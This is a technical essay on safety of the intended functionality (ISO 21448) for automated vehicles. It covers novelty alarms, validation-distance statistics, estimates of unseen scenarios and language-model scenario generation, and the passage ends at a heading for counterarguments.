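# Runtime novelty alarms and the discovery of unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448

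## What ISO 21448 asks for and what a novelty alarm does

ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when an automated driving function works as designed, but the design or the perception behind it is inadequate for the driving conditions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which engineers shorten to SOTIF. It covers functions that depend on perceiving the surroundings accurately, from emergency braking to driverless cars, and it applies from the first specification to the years after sale.

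ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of technical performance, and it contributes to hazardous behaviour only when something in the surroundings activates it. In one example from the definitions, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard, forcing the driver behind to react. No sensor has failed and the software follows its specification, but the perception algorithm is not accurate enough for that sign in those circumstances.

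Hardware faults and software errors fall under an older series of standards, ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a type of systematic fault, but treats them separately because the countermeasures differ. ISO 21448 also names machine learning as an area where these insufficiencies matter especially. This makes sense because nobody writes down what a trained detector should do for every possible arrangement of pixels.

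### A tree trunk on a trailer

A driverless taxi approaches a stopped trailer on a city street. The trailer carries a tree trunk that sticks out four metres behind it at windscreen height. The taxi's object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises, draws a correct box around the trailer but misses the trunk. The planning software uses that box to plan a stop two metres behind the trailer, so the taxi's bonnet and windscreen hit the last two metres of the trunk.

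In ISO 21448's terms, the whole episode is a scenario, a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events. The projecting trunk is the triggering condition, the specific condition in the scenario that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The kind of insufficiency it activates depends on the developer's specification. If the specification never mentioned loads that stick out, the insufficiency is in the specification. ISO gives the similar example of an uncommon road sign missing from a specification. If the specification did require the detector to find such loads and the detector misses this one, the insufficiency is one of performance. Either way, the detector's short box is what ISO calls an output insufficiency, an error in one component. It leads to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle only when the planner acts on the box and no other component corrects it.

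The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer specified that the function should operate, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The taxi is inside its ODD throughout, on a permitted street in clear weather at a permitted speed, so a check for leaving the ODD would not trigger.

### The four areas

ISO published a forerunner of the 2022 standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), as a "publicly available specification", a form it uses ahead of a full standard. The 2019 edition sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the function behaves hazardously in them.

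| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

In 2019 the term was "unsafe". The draft that national standards bodies voted on in early 2021, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), already used "hazardous", and the 2022 edition keeps that word and the four areas. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that would cause hazardous behaviour and that the developer has not identified. The taxi's encounter with the trunk is therefore in Area 3 until someone at the company identifies it, when it becomes a known hazardous scenario and moves to Area 2. It is harder to say how much a developer must understand about a scenario before it counts as identified, and the 2022 definitions have no entry for a known or an unknown scenario.

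Under the 2019 edition, developers should shrink Area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use, which moves scenarios into Area 1. They should also shrink Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", and each hazardous scenario they detect there moves to Area 2. ISO suggests picturing the size of an area as the proportion of scenarios in it. This can mislead because risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a thousand scenarios that a fleet meets once a century may matter less than one that it meets every week.

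A scenario can also leave Area 3 without being discovered. Suppose the developer adds a lidar check that stops the taxi for any solid object in its path, however the detector classifies it. The trunk scenario is then no longer hazardous, and it moves directly to Area 4 even though nobody at the company has ever thought of it. In 2019 ISO set Area 4 aside as unnecessary for its purposes. But Area 4 is hard to ignore for a vehicle with a novelty alarm, because the alarm may remove hazards without anyone discovering them, and because most of the unfamiliar things that trigger it will be harmless.

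### The work, clause by clause

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 set out the activities. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises them, and the 2019 edition of the standard gives worked examples for most of them.

Under Clause 5, specification and design, the developer describes the function, its sensors and algorithms, and their limits. In the 2019 text, this description includes the countermeasure for each known limit, and the developer updates it on every pass through the later clauses. For the taxi, it would include, for instance, the range at which the detector can no longer detect small objects.

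Clause 6 identifies what the vehicle could do that would hurt someone, without yet considering the causes. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a hazardous behaviour drops out of the analysis if people can generally control every hazard that follows from it, or if no harm results. Driving into an obstacle meets neither condition, especially in a taxi with no driver. The developer then sets an acceptance criterion, the stated level below which residual risk counts as reasonable. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place.

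An acceptance criterion is a statement about risk, and testers need something they can measure. That is the validation target, a value such as kilometres driven without a given event, which the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's own example, unintended emergency braking. The benchmark is the human driver: false braking by the system should be no likelier than the rear-end collisions that people cause. With *M* for the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* for the yearly number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

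*B* = *M* / *A*.

The example uses a high estimate of *M* and a low estimate of *A*, which makes *B* long and the requirement strict. A safety factor greater than 1 can make it stricter. If false braking events occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), a system that just fails the criterion, with one event per *B* kilometres, has a probability of e^(−*D*/*B*) of covering *D* kilometres without any. That probability falls to 5% when *D* is about 3*B*, so a criterion of one event per million kilometres becomes a target of roughly three million kilometres without an event. The developer repeats the calculation for each hazardous behaviour.

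Clause 7 returns to causes. Engineers look for potential insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them. The 2019 edition recommends working from the known limits of a component to scenarios that would expose them, and also from weather, roads and human misuse to the limits they might strain. At this stage, someone at a desk who asks what can stick out of a vehicle will find the tree trunk for almost no money, while other ways of searching cost far more.

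Under clause 8, the developer modifies the function if the system's response to a triggering condition is not acceptable. The developer can improve the system, restrict it, or have it hand control to the driver. In one example from 2019, low afternoon sun blinds a camera, and the function continues with less authority, using radar and the other sensors. After a modification, the developer repeats the process from clause 5.

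Clause 9 sets the verification and validation strategy, meaning which tests will show that the acceptance criteria hold and why those tests are suitable. Clause 10 applies the strategy to known scenarios. The 2019 edition gives the example of a radar-based emergency brake that reacts to manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans. After modifications, the only known trigger left is a moving can. The developer leaves it in, assuming that a moving can in front of the car is very improbable. So a known hazardous scenario may stay in a released product if its risk is acceptable.

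Clause 11 deals with the unknown scenarios. Nobody can list them, so the developer uses real-world exploration and long-term fleet tests to look for them and estimates the risk from those that have not turned up. Clause 12 covers the argument, based on the results, that the function is safe enough, and the recommendation on release. In 2019, the recommendation could be acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. Among other questions, reviewers considered whether the function reaches, when necessary, a state without unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users. The 2022 term for this state is the minimal risk condition, which is usually a safe stop that ends a trip the vehicle cannot complete.

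Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, covers operation. It requires the developer to set up field monitoring, which means collecting and evaluating safety-relevant events after release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this includes checking whether the residual risk estimate made at release was accurate.

### What the developer must show before release

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 calls for an evaluation of the residual risk due to unknown hazardous scenarios, which presupposes that some remain. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the test results must show that this risk complies with the acceptance criteria. The definitions also allow for unknowns, since a functional insufficiency may be "known or unknown at a given point in the system lifecycle". People sometimes summarise these requirements as a duty to find every unknown hazardous scenario before the first car is sold,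 but ISO does not impose that duty, and no developer could prove that they had met it.

This is more lenient than the popular version, but driving the target distance is not enough, because the 2019 edition also calls for effort. It also does not let a good average excuse a failure that always occurs in a particular situation. For example, a structure that always triggers hard emergency braking can be unacceptable even if few cars in the fleet ever pass it. A trunk that the taxi would hit every time seems similar, once somebody knows about it.

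The residual-risk route becomes harder to follow in practice as automation increases. Betschinske and colleagues report that applying the usual derivation to highly automated vehicles in the same way as to driver assistance gives infeasibly long test distances. They reviewed the published methods for reducing the distance and found that each had a substantial shortcoming and none could replace road testing altogether. Developers therefore have good reason to want credit for a device that catches unknown scenarios as they happen.

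The changes between the 2019 and 2022 editions matter for that ambition. The 2019 edition was written mainly for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of the usual automation scale, where a person supervises, and ISO warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 edition covers levels 1 to 5. A driverless taxi is level 4, so the system has to bring itself to safety within its domain, with no driver as a fallback. The 2022 edition also made the hazard model more precise, changing "triggering event" to "triggering condition" and "performance limitation" to "performance insufficiency". The 2019 edition gave the validation target as an example of an acceptance criterion, while the 2022 edition defines each term separately. The text will change again, as work on the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the study of a working draft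 on 3 July 2026, with the 2022 scope statement so far unaltered.

### What a novelty alarm computes

A novelty alarm is a signal that a vehicle raises while driving when its input, or the output of its perception, looks unlike the data from development. Machine-learning researchers call the technique out-of-distribution detection. At bottom it is a score and a threshold. For each camera image *x*, software computes a number *s*(*x*) that should be low for familiar images and high for strange ones, and the alarm fires when

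*s*(*x*) > *t*.

The score can be computed in many ways. Some methods take the perception network's internal features, a long list of numbers it computes from each image, and measure their distance from the features of the development images. Others use the detector's uncertainty, so the score rises when the probabilities it assigns to "car", "lorry" and "pedestrian" are all middling. A third group trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their outputs differ.

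The developer usually picks the threshold *t* from ordinary data. Suppose that 99.9% of the images from normal test drives score below *t*. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the alarm would fire on about 36 images in an hour of normal driving. Developers can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold or waiting for several high scores in a row before acting, but then some real surprises will trigger the alarm late or never.

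The alarm outputs one score and a yes or no. It does not identify the object as a tree trunk, estimate the danger, or control the brakes. Unfamiliarity and hazard can each occur without the other. A trailer with a waterfall painted on its doors may score very high and pose no problem. The road sign in ISO's braking example may be ordinary and score low, yet the car brakes for it anyway.

How the alarm responds to the trunk depends on what the developer chooses to score. If the score covers the whole image, the road, the sky and the trailer are all familiar, and from far off the trunk fills only a small patch, so the score may climb only as the taxi gets close. Scoring each detected object is worse, because the box around the trailer gets a confident, low score and the trunk has no box to score. In the 2019 edition, ISO singled out errors that a component reports with high confidence as something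 for designers to consider, because a system may already ignore low-confidence values by design.

Time matters too. At 40 km/h, braking at 3 metres per second squared, the taxi needs about 21 metres to stop. An alarm that fires 15 metres from the end of the trunk is correct and too late for a full stop at that rate. The useful measure is therefore the timely detection rate, the share of encounters with unknown hazardous scenarios in which the alarm fires early enough for the reaction to work. The reaction here is whatever the vehicle does because the alarm fired, such as slowing, switching to another sensor channel or stopping. (ISO's own entry for the word is wider and takes in any actor's response to an action in a scene.)

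### Where an alarm could enter the work

The alarm can be a design measure under clause 8. The 2019 edition lists two similar measures among the possible improvements: detecting that something is disturbing a sensor, and recognising that the vehicle is leaving its ODD, each followed by a suitable change in how the vehicle operates. But ISO describes the second as recognition of a "known unsupported environmental condition". An engineer can write and test a detector for a listed condition such as heavy snow, but the trunk is not listed. The 2022 edition comes closer to covering the alarm. It defines the fallback as the response that takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and one possible trigger is the detection of a functional insufficiency. It is debatable whether an unusual score counts as detecting an insufficiency, because the score measures the input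 and the insufficiency is in the system.

There are also alternatives to the alarm as a design measure. In another 2019 example, the detector classes a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then rejects the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. A separate braking system with its own sensing and processing mitigates the collision, and neither system has to recognise the skateboarder as novel.

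Before release, the alarm can help engineers discover unknown hazardous scenarios as part of the work under clauses 7 and 11. Test fleets record far more driving than engineers can watch, so engineers can use the novelty score to decide which recordings to watch first. The vehicle doesn't have to react to the alarm, so the alarm can come late. If it fired a second after the taxi had passed a trailer with a projecting load in the next lane, the recording would be just as useful. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time but doesn't make a passenger uncomfortable, so the threshold can be much lower than it would be in service.

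After release, the same signal can support field monitoring under clause 13. Each alarm marks a stretch of driving that the vehicle can save and send to the developer, from streets and seasons that the test fleet never covered. However, alarms select moments when the score was high, so the collection misses a trunk that scored low unless something else, such as a collision, draws attention to that trip.

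## Searching for unknown hazardous scenarios before release

A search for unknown hazardous scenarios usually begins with desk analysis, continues in simulation and ends with driving on public roads. Desk analysis and simulation cost less than driving, but they can only produce scenarios that someone builds from elements already on a list. Driving can also reveal scenarios with unlisted elements, though rare ones turn up very slowly.

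### Analysis, simulation and driving

In desk analysis under clause 7, engineers work from component limits to scenarios and from the environment to component limits. An engineer starting from the limits might note that the taxi's detector draws boxes only around the kinds of object in its training data, and then ask what other kinds of solid object could be on a street.

ISO's 2019 edition lists conditions for analysis that starts from the environment. Those for algorithms include construction sites, wrong-way drivers and traffic jams with a corridor for emergency vehicles. Those for sensors include glare, interference from other cars' radar and heavy woollen coats, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. In an example close to the tree trunk, automated parking can become hazardous when a big item sticks out of the car's own open boot. ISO's countermeasure is to allow automated parking only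 with the boot closed. An engineer who reads this could easily go on to ask about loads on other vehicles, but the method doesn't require it.

A companion standard for motorways, ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), explains why developers need both directions of analysis. Analysis that starts from the environment considers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. Regulators and manufacturers can therefore reuse the results for different systems, but the analysis leaves out the mistakes of a particular machine-learning classifier. The companion standard also suggests varying the properties of a known hazardous scenario to look for similar unknown ones. For example, an engineer could start with a trailer whose load sticks out one metre, then vary the load's length, height and thickness until the taxi no longer stops in time.

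In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) combine operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours, such as lane changes and unprotected left turns, to derive families of test scenarios. They offer the list as an illustration and do not claim it is complete. A grid like this reveals untested combinations of the listed conditions and behaviours, but it leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

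Engineers use simulation when there are too many combinations for people to work through. An engineer describes a scenario with ranges, for instance a car driving at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h, and software picks the exact values. Other tests randomise the sensor input, with flipped images or false radar targets. Simulation is good for finding the speed or distance at which a safe response becomes a collision. It misses whatever the simulated world does not contain, and Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too crude to replace road testing. They also point out that testing in steps, such as trying the pedestrian at 2, 4 and 6 km/h, assumes that nothing surprising happens at 3, which is not true in general.

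Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios, all published before 2023. They concluded that the existing techniques did not produce scenarios that meet the requirements of ISO 21448. Many of the techniques focused more on moving road users than on the rest of the scene. Birkemeyer and colleagues also blamed the standard, which requires coverage of the operating conditions but gives no metric for completeness.

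Long-term and fleet tests expose the vehicle to situations that nobody thought of, at roughly the rate at which they occur. ISO 21448 calls for a rationale that the test conditions represent real operation, which is hard to provide. If the test fleet never visits forestry towns, driving more kilometres will not lead to many encounters with tree trunks. Test driving also misses hazards that pass without consequence. When the taxi passes a trailer with a projecting load in the next lane, the only trace is a bounding box that is four metres too short, which nobody will notice unless they look for it.

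### What a finding must record

A detected hazardous scenario moves into Area 2, but an unusual image alone gives the developer little to use in the later clauses. The developer needs five entries to modify the function, retest it and judge the risk.

| Entry | The taxi and the trunk | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Taxi approaches a stopped trailer at 40 km/h on a city street in clear weather | To reproduce the case |
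| Triggering condition | Load projects four metres at windscreen height | To look for relatives, such as pipes and ladders |
| Functional insufficiency | Detector boxes the trailer and misses the load | To choose a modification |
| Hazardous behaviour | Taxi plans its stop too far forward and hits the trunk | To judge severity and pick the acceptance criterion |
| Frequency | Encounters per kilometre, and the share that go wrong | To compare the risk with the criterion |

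Reproducibility matters because ISO expects developers to retest, on every release, the triggers that caused potentially hazardous behaviour in earlier tests.

The frequency entry needs two numbers because, as Betschinske and colleagues set out, the rate of a hazardous behaviour is a product:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the triggering condition × probability of the behaviour, given the condition.

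If the fleet meets a projecting load once every 400,000 km and the taxi fails to stop for one in five of them, the hazardous behaviour occurs once every 2 million km. A single discovery doesn't establish either rate, but engineers can measure them separately, the first by searching old recordings for projecting loads and the second by repeatedly staging the encounter on a test track. If each estimate holds with 97.5% confidence, their product holds with at least 95% confidence.

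A finding with some of these entries missing is at least a lead. Whether it already makes the scenario known is a separate question.

### Using a novelty detector on recordings

A novelty detector can pick out possible unknown hazardous scenarios from driving that the test fleet has already done. A hundred test cars that each record ten images a second for eight hours produce 28.8 million images a day. Software scores every image for novelty, joins neighbouring high-scoring images into clips, discards near-duplicates and ranks the remaining clips. If the engineers have time for 500 clips, they watch the top 500, so nobody has to choose a score threshold in advance.

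The engineers then have to find out whether an unusual clip is hazardous. They can replay the recording through the current perception and planning software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common industry practice for software changes. For the trailer in the next lane, replay would show the short box but not the collision, because the recording contains only the views the taxi had from its own lane. To reproduce the collision, the engineers must rebuild the scene in simulation or on a test track with the trailer in the taxi's path.

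This differs from an alarm while driving in more than timing. The offline software can spend minutes on an image, run a network too large for the car, and use the frames recorded after the moment of interest as well as those before it. An alarm has a fraction of a second and the frames so far. So if the offline ranking puts nine out of ten projecting loads in front of an engineer, this says almost nothing about the timely detection rate of an alarm in service. Nor does the offline search reduce any risk by itself, since the taxi is no safer until somebody changes it. (Test driving with the alarm switched on is another matter, and bears on the risk reduction a developer may claim.)

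Like the alarm, the ranking misses hazards that look ordinary, such as the misread road sign. A sensible developer therefore adds clips selected for other reasons, such as a disagreement between lidar and camera or a takeover by the test driver, and a random sample of the rest.

The random sample matters most for the frequency entry. If 30 of the 500 top-ranked clips show projecting loads, that 6% rate can't be applied to driving in general, because the software chose those clips for being odd. Suppose the engineers also watch 2,000 random clips from the million that ranked low and find one more projecting load. They would then estimate that about 500 of the million clips show one, with a very wide margin of error. On that estimate, the 30 from the top of the list are a small minority of the total.

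### When to stop driving

The validation distance answers a narrower question than the search does, because it concerns the rate of one hazardous behaviour at a time. The earlier target of three million kilometres, for a tolerated rate of one event per million, is a case of a general formula. With *A* for the tolerated rate and *α* for the accepted chance that a system just at that rate passes by luck, the distance is

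*D* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

At 95% confidence *α* is 0.05, which gives the factor of 3. A tolerated rate of one event per 10 million km therefore requires about 30 million km with no event. A hundred cars each driving 500 km a day would need 600 days.

The developer can choose in advance to allow one or two events, but the same Poisson statistics then require a longer drive, about 47 million km with at most one event or 63 million km with at most two. A developer who planned for zero events and sees one at 28 million km may not extend the drive. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending it gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so the 5% limit on that risk no longer holds. The test has failed, and the developer must start a new one, after modifying the system if the event was serious enough.

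A system that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. A system with one event per 20 million km, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of covering 30 million km without an event. For an 80% chance, its event rate must be about 13 times lower than the tolerated rate.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67%, which would cut the 30 million km to about 11 million, while 99% would raise it to 46 million. (They put the ratio between those two levels at 4.6, but the formula gives about 4.2.) They found no one in the literature who proposed saving distance by accepting less confidence, and they warn that others may see an unjustified cut as negligence.

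### The emergency-braking example and how to shorten it

Suppose that, in the standard's emergency-braking example, the benchmark of human rear-end collisions gives a tolerated rate of one per 10 million km. A requirement of 30 million km without false braking then treats every false braking as a crash, which is too strict. Somebody must be driving close behind, that driver must fail to brake in time, and the crash must be bad enough to count. Dividing the tolerated rate of harm by the probabilities of these three steps gives the tolerated rate of false braking:

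*R* = *A* / (P(exposed) × P(not controlled) × P(severe enough)).

If a car is close behind in one of every five false brakings, its driver fails to stop in one of ten of those cases, and every resulting crash counts as harm, then one false braking in 50 does harm. The tolerated rate of false braking therefore rises to one per 200,000 km, and the required distance falls from 30 million km to 600,000 km.

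This is a large saving, and Betschinske and colleagues count the method among the few that are ready to use. However, the probabilities may depend on the system. If the radar reacts mainly to gantries on busy motorways, a car will nearly always be close behind, and the one-in-five figure will be wrong. The developer must also add up the contributions if several hazardous behaviours can cause the same harm.

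Another idea is to count precursors to false braking. The braking software often falsely predicts a collision without going on to brake, and frequent events are quicker to measure than rare ones. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, a tolerated braking rate of one per 200,000 km becomes a tolerated prediction rate of one per 2,000 km, which a short drive can check. But establishing the one-in-100 limit at 95% confidence takes about 300 false predictions without a single braking. At one per 2,000 km, the fleet needs 600,000 km to collect them, as much as it would need to test the braking rate directly. The method therefore reduces driving only if recordings from earlier vehicles can supply the 300 predictions, and the developer must then show that the old recordings provoke the same sort of false predictions in the new system. Betschinske and colleagues list this as an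 open problem.

They reviewed other ways to shorten the drive as well.

| Approach | Source of the saving | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | Each independent channel gets a weaker target | Channels may fail for the same reason |
| Sequential testing | The test can continue after an event | A shorter minimum drive at 99% confidence means rejecting a good system more than 92% of the time |
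| Knowledge from earlier vehicles | It counts as evidence before the drive starts | No standard way to convert it into numbers, and small software changes can alter behaviour |
| High-yield routes | Cars drive where failures cluster | No worked-out correction back to ordinary driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Near misses predict the rate of collisions | Results depend heavily on how one measures a near miss |
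| Old recordings adapted to new sensors | Kilometres get used twice | The only evidence that it works is a company press release from 2021 |
| Scenario-based testing | Selected cases replace kilometres | No accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

Statistical assumptions can change the required test distance. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution of belief about the event rate before any driving. The widely used Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low rates, which reduces the distance from 30 million km to about 19 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues advise against this reduction and recommend a flat prior, which gives the original 30 million.

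Of these approaches, they give priority to research on precursors and near misses, because developers also learn from it how the system comes to fail. They expect developers will still need road data to check whether their test scenarios cover real-world conditions.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A long drive without an event puts an upper bound on the rate of one hazardous behaviour, but it does not show how many kinds of trigger the fleet has yet to encounter. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this by counting the kinds seen exactly once.

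Take an early test stage in which the fleet has covered 1 million km and the engineers have logged 200 triggering events, meaning occasions on which some triggering condition exposed an insufficiency. They sort the events by type and find 14 types with a single event each. The estimated probability that the next triggering event will be of a new type is

14 / 200 = 7%.

The fleet meets a triggering event every 5,000 km on average, so it should meet a new type about every 5,000 / 0.07 ≈ 71,000 km.

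The estimate does not require knowing how many types exist. Suppose a type occurs at rate *λ* per kilometre. After *D* kilometres, the probability that the fleet has met it exactly once is *λD*e^(−*λD*). The probability that the fleet has not met it at all is e^(−*λD*), and in that case it adds *λ* to the rate at which new types will appear. Its expected contribution to that rate is therefore *λ*e^(−*λD*), which is the probability of meeting it exactly once divided by *D*. Summed over all types, the expected rate of new types equals the expected number of types met exactly once divided by the distance, here 14 per million km.

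At this rate, the fleet would meet about 140 events of new types in 10 million km. The tolerated rate is one hazardous event in that distance, so at most one of the 140 could be allowed to end in hazardous behaviour. The developer should therefore keep searching at this stage.

The estimate assumes that events occur independently, that test driving resembles later operation, and that the software stays the same. It also assumes that engineers notice every event and sort them consistently. If one engineer files a projecting ladder and a projecting tree trunk as separate types and another files both under "projecting load", they will get different numbers of single finds from the same recordings. Clips that a novelty detector picked are not valid input because they are not a fair sample of driving. The count of 14 is also small and could as easily have been 10 or 18, which would put the next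 new type anywhere from 56,000 to 100,000 km away.

Rare types cause a more serious problem, because the estimate applies only to the next stretch of driving and does not show whether more searching will help. The 14 single finds could be expected from 38 uncommon types that each occur once per million km, or from 14,000 very rare types that each occur once per billion km. After the first million kilometres, the estimate is the same in both cases, and correct. After 10 million, a fleet facing the uncommon types has almost certainly met all 38, and new ones have practically stopped appearing. A fleet facing the very rare types has found, and perhaps fixed, about 140 of them, and still meets a new one every 72,000 km. The number of types seen exactly twice in the first million kilometres gives a hint about which case applies, since about seven of the uncommon types would be seen twice but almost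 none of the very rare ones.

Betschinske and colleagues mention a method by Hauer and others for calculating the probability that a set of driving data has missed a scenario type of a given frequency. If encounters are independent, a type that occurs once per 10 million km has a 90% chance of staying unseen during the first million. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 30 million km, the same distance as in the stopping rule and for the same reason.

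### Scenarios written by language models

Language models might find some of the scenarios that desk analysis misses, because their training text describes far more situations than a team of engineers has seen. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) present a generator of this kind and claim that it provides an automated way to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. It starts from written descriptions of the environment, the system and its safety requirements, whereas several earlier systems they review start from crash reports, failure logs or a user's description of the scenario.

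In one method that runs entirely on a laptop, a language model writes scenarios in batches of four, a different model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the system under test completes 45 or fewer runs, crashes more than 24 times or reaches less than three-quarters of its targets on average, the program prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise it prompts for scenarios unlike the recent ones.

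Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot, not a road vehicle. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting stationary obstacles. The 512 scenarios generated by language models caused more failed runs and more collisions than the 512 from each of two random generators. In one of the language models' scenarios, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot collided 144 times in 50 runs.

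The comparison somewhat overstates the language models' advantage, because they usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, while the random generators spread their choices over the range. A random generator fixed at the maximum would have shown how much of the difference came from placement and how much from crowding. The robot had also trained with only five movable obstacles, all of the smallest size, and then faced up to ten that could be three times as large. An engineer could have predicted from the training settings that it would have trouble in crowded rooms.

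The claim about Area 3 can be tested against the five entries of the discovery record. An exact layout that anyone can rerun supplies the scenario, and collision counts supply the hazardous behaviour. Hodge and colleagues also treat running out of time as a safety risk because they assume a stuck robot may end up hitting something.

The triggering condition is less certain, because it comes from a description that the language model wrote before the simulation ran. For a revised version of the crowded scenario, the model described fewer obstacles near the start and a clear corridor. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs instead of two, which the description does not explain. The functional insufficiency is also an inference, because Hodge and colleagues did not have the disk space to keep logs of the robot's actions.

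Fifty runs show how often the robot fails in a given layout, but nothing shows how often a robot in operation would meet that layout. The program also deliberately repeats whatever causes failures, so its results cannot supply that frequency or be used in a Good–Turing estimate. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage, and that some scenarios broke the ten-obstacle limit and so fell outside the conditions specified for the robot.

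The claim is therefore fair for individual scenarios in the simulated room, provided an engineer confirms the cause, but it does not support any estimate of the remaining risk. For the taxi, a language model would be most useful as an easy source of suggestions for the clause 7 analysis. It would probably mention a tree trunk if asked what could stick out of a trailer. The developer would still have to run the simulation to see whether the detector misses it, and search the fleet's recordings to learn how often such trailers are on the road.

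## Deciding whether an alarm makes a scenario known

Suppose the taxi now has a novelty alarm. As it approaches the trailer, the score passes the threshold and the alarm fires 30 metres from the end of the trunk. The taxi brakes to a stop with about nine metres to spare. Nobody at the company has ever considered projecting loads. The developer has to decide whether this scenario still belongs in Area 3.

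This decision matters at release because the developer can test known hazardous scenarios one at a time under clause 10 of ISO 21448, but can only estimate the risk from unknown ones under clause 11. If a developer counted every scenario that sets off the alarm as known, it could move much of the risk from clause 11 to clause 10 without finding any new hazards. That would be a mistake because a scenario becomes known only when someone at the company identifies it, although the alarm and the reaction it triggers can make the scenario less dangerous before then. There are reasonable arguments for the opposite view, and some of the standard's wording supports them.

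### Who knows, what they know and when

"Known" describes what the developer has established, such as the limits it records in the specification. The taxi has much less information. In the 2019 edition, ISO points out that, outside a simulation, any description of a scene is incomplete, uncertain and dependent on the observer. The taxi's description of the street includes a road and a trailer but not the trunk. The alarm adds a high score to this description without adding the missing trunk.

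Whether an alarm makes a scenario known is harder to decide when a remote operator is involved. If the taxi stops and the operator uses its cameras to guide it round the trunk, a person has recognised the load during the encounter. But unless the operator reports it, the specification doesn't change, and the next taxi to encounter a trunk will have the same detector.

People can also know more or less about a scenario.

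| What someone has established | In the taxi's case | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unusual | The score exceeded the threshold | The alarm, during the encounter |
| Which scenario it is | A stopped trailer carries a load that projects four metres | An engineer who watches the recording |
| What triggers the hazard | The detector misses the projecting load, so the planner stops the taxi too far forward | An engineer who replays or stages the encounter |
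| Whether the response is acceptable | Collisions with such loads are rare enough to meet the acceptance criterion, or they are not | The developer, with data on frequency and severity |

A scenario counts as known and hazardous only if the developer knows which scenario it is and that the taxi behaves hazardously in it. An engineer who has watched a taxi drive into a trunk knows both before finding out whether the detector or the planner was at fault. The developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, so the discovery record has an entry for it.

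ISO's 2021 draft calls a weakness a "potential functional insufficiency" when nobody has yet established that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. A saved alarm recording is at most a sign of such a weakness until somebody looks at it.

It also matters when a scenario becomes known. If an engineer at a desk thinks of projecting loads in January, the developer can fix the detector before any taxi meets one. If an alarm fires in March and an engineer identifies the trunk in April, the knowledge helps every taxi from the next software update onwards, but the passengers in March depended on the alarm and the reaction alone.

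### The case for calling it known

Engineers usually know scenarios as classes rather than one by one. "A pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h" covers many crossings that nobody has tested individually. ISO's 2019 edition has a similar idea in the use case, a generalised field of application that is usually described more abstractly than by a list of scenarios. "The input is unfamiliar" could be another such class. The developer would specify a response to it, such as slowing and stopping, and test that response on a track with objects the detector has never seen. If the taxi later met a tree trunk, it would respond as specified for that class.

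Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, go further and identify driving in surroundings that differ too much from the training data as a major hazard in itself. They argue that the SOTIF process should produce a safety requirement for software that rejects such input. This software, which they call a supervisor, does the same job as a novelty alarm. On this view, the developer had already identified the hazard before the taxi encountered the trunk.

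The standard's texts also accept responses to conditions that the vehicle has only partly diagnosed. In ISO's 2021 draft, the fallback can follow either a detected functional insufficiency or a detected "potentially hazardous behaviour". One example is a sensor blocked by ice. The vehicle doesn't need to establish whether ice, mud or a plastic bag is covering the sensor, and engineers still regard a blocked sensor as a known problem. Perhaps they could regard unfamiliar input the same way.

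Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make a further argument in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry. They consider a specification that requires a system to detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs, and "person" is also ambiguous. Because words are not precise enough, they conclude that the developer must treat the training data as part of the specification. If that is right, an input unlike the data lies outside the specification, and an alarm that detects it has found a gap in the specification. ISO 21448 counts such a gap as a functional insufficiency.

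### The case against

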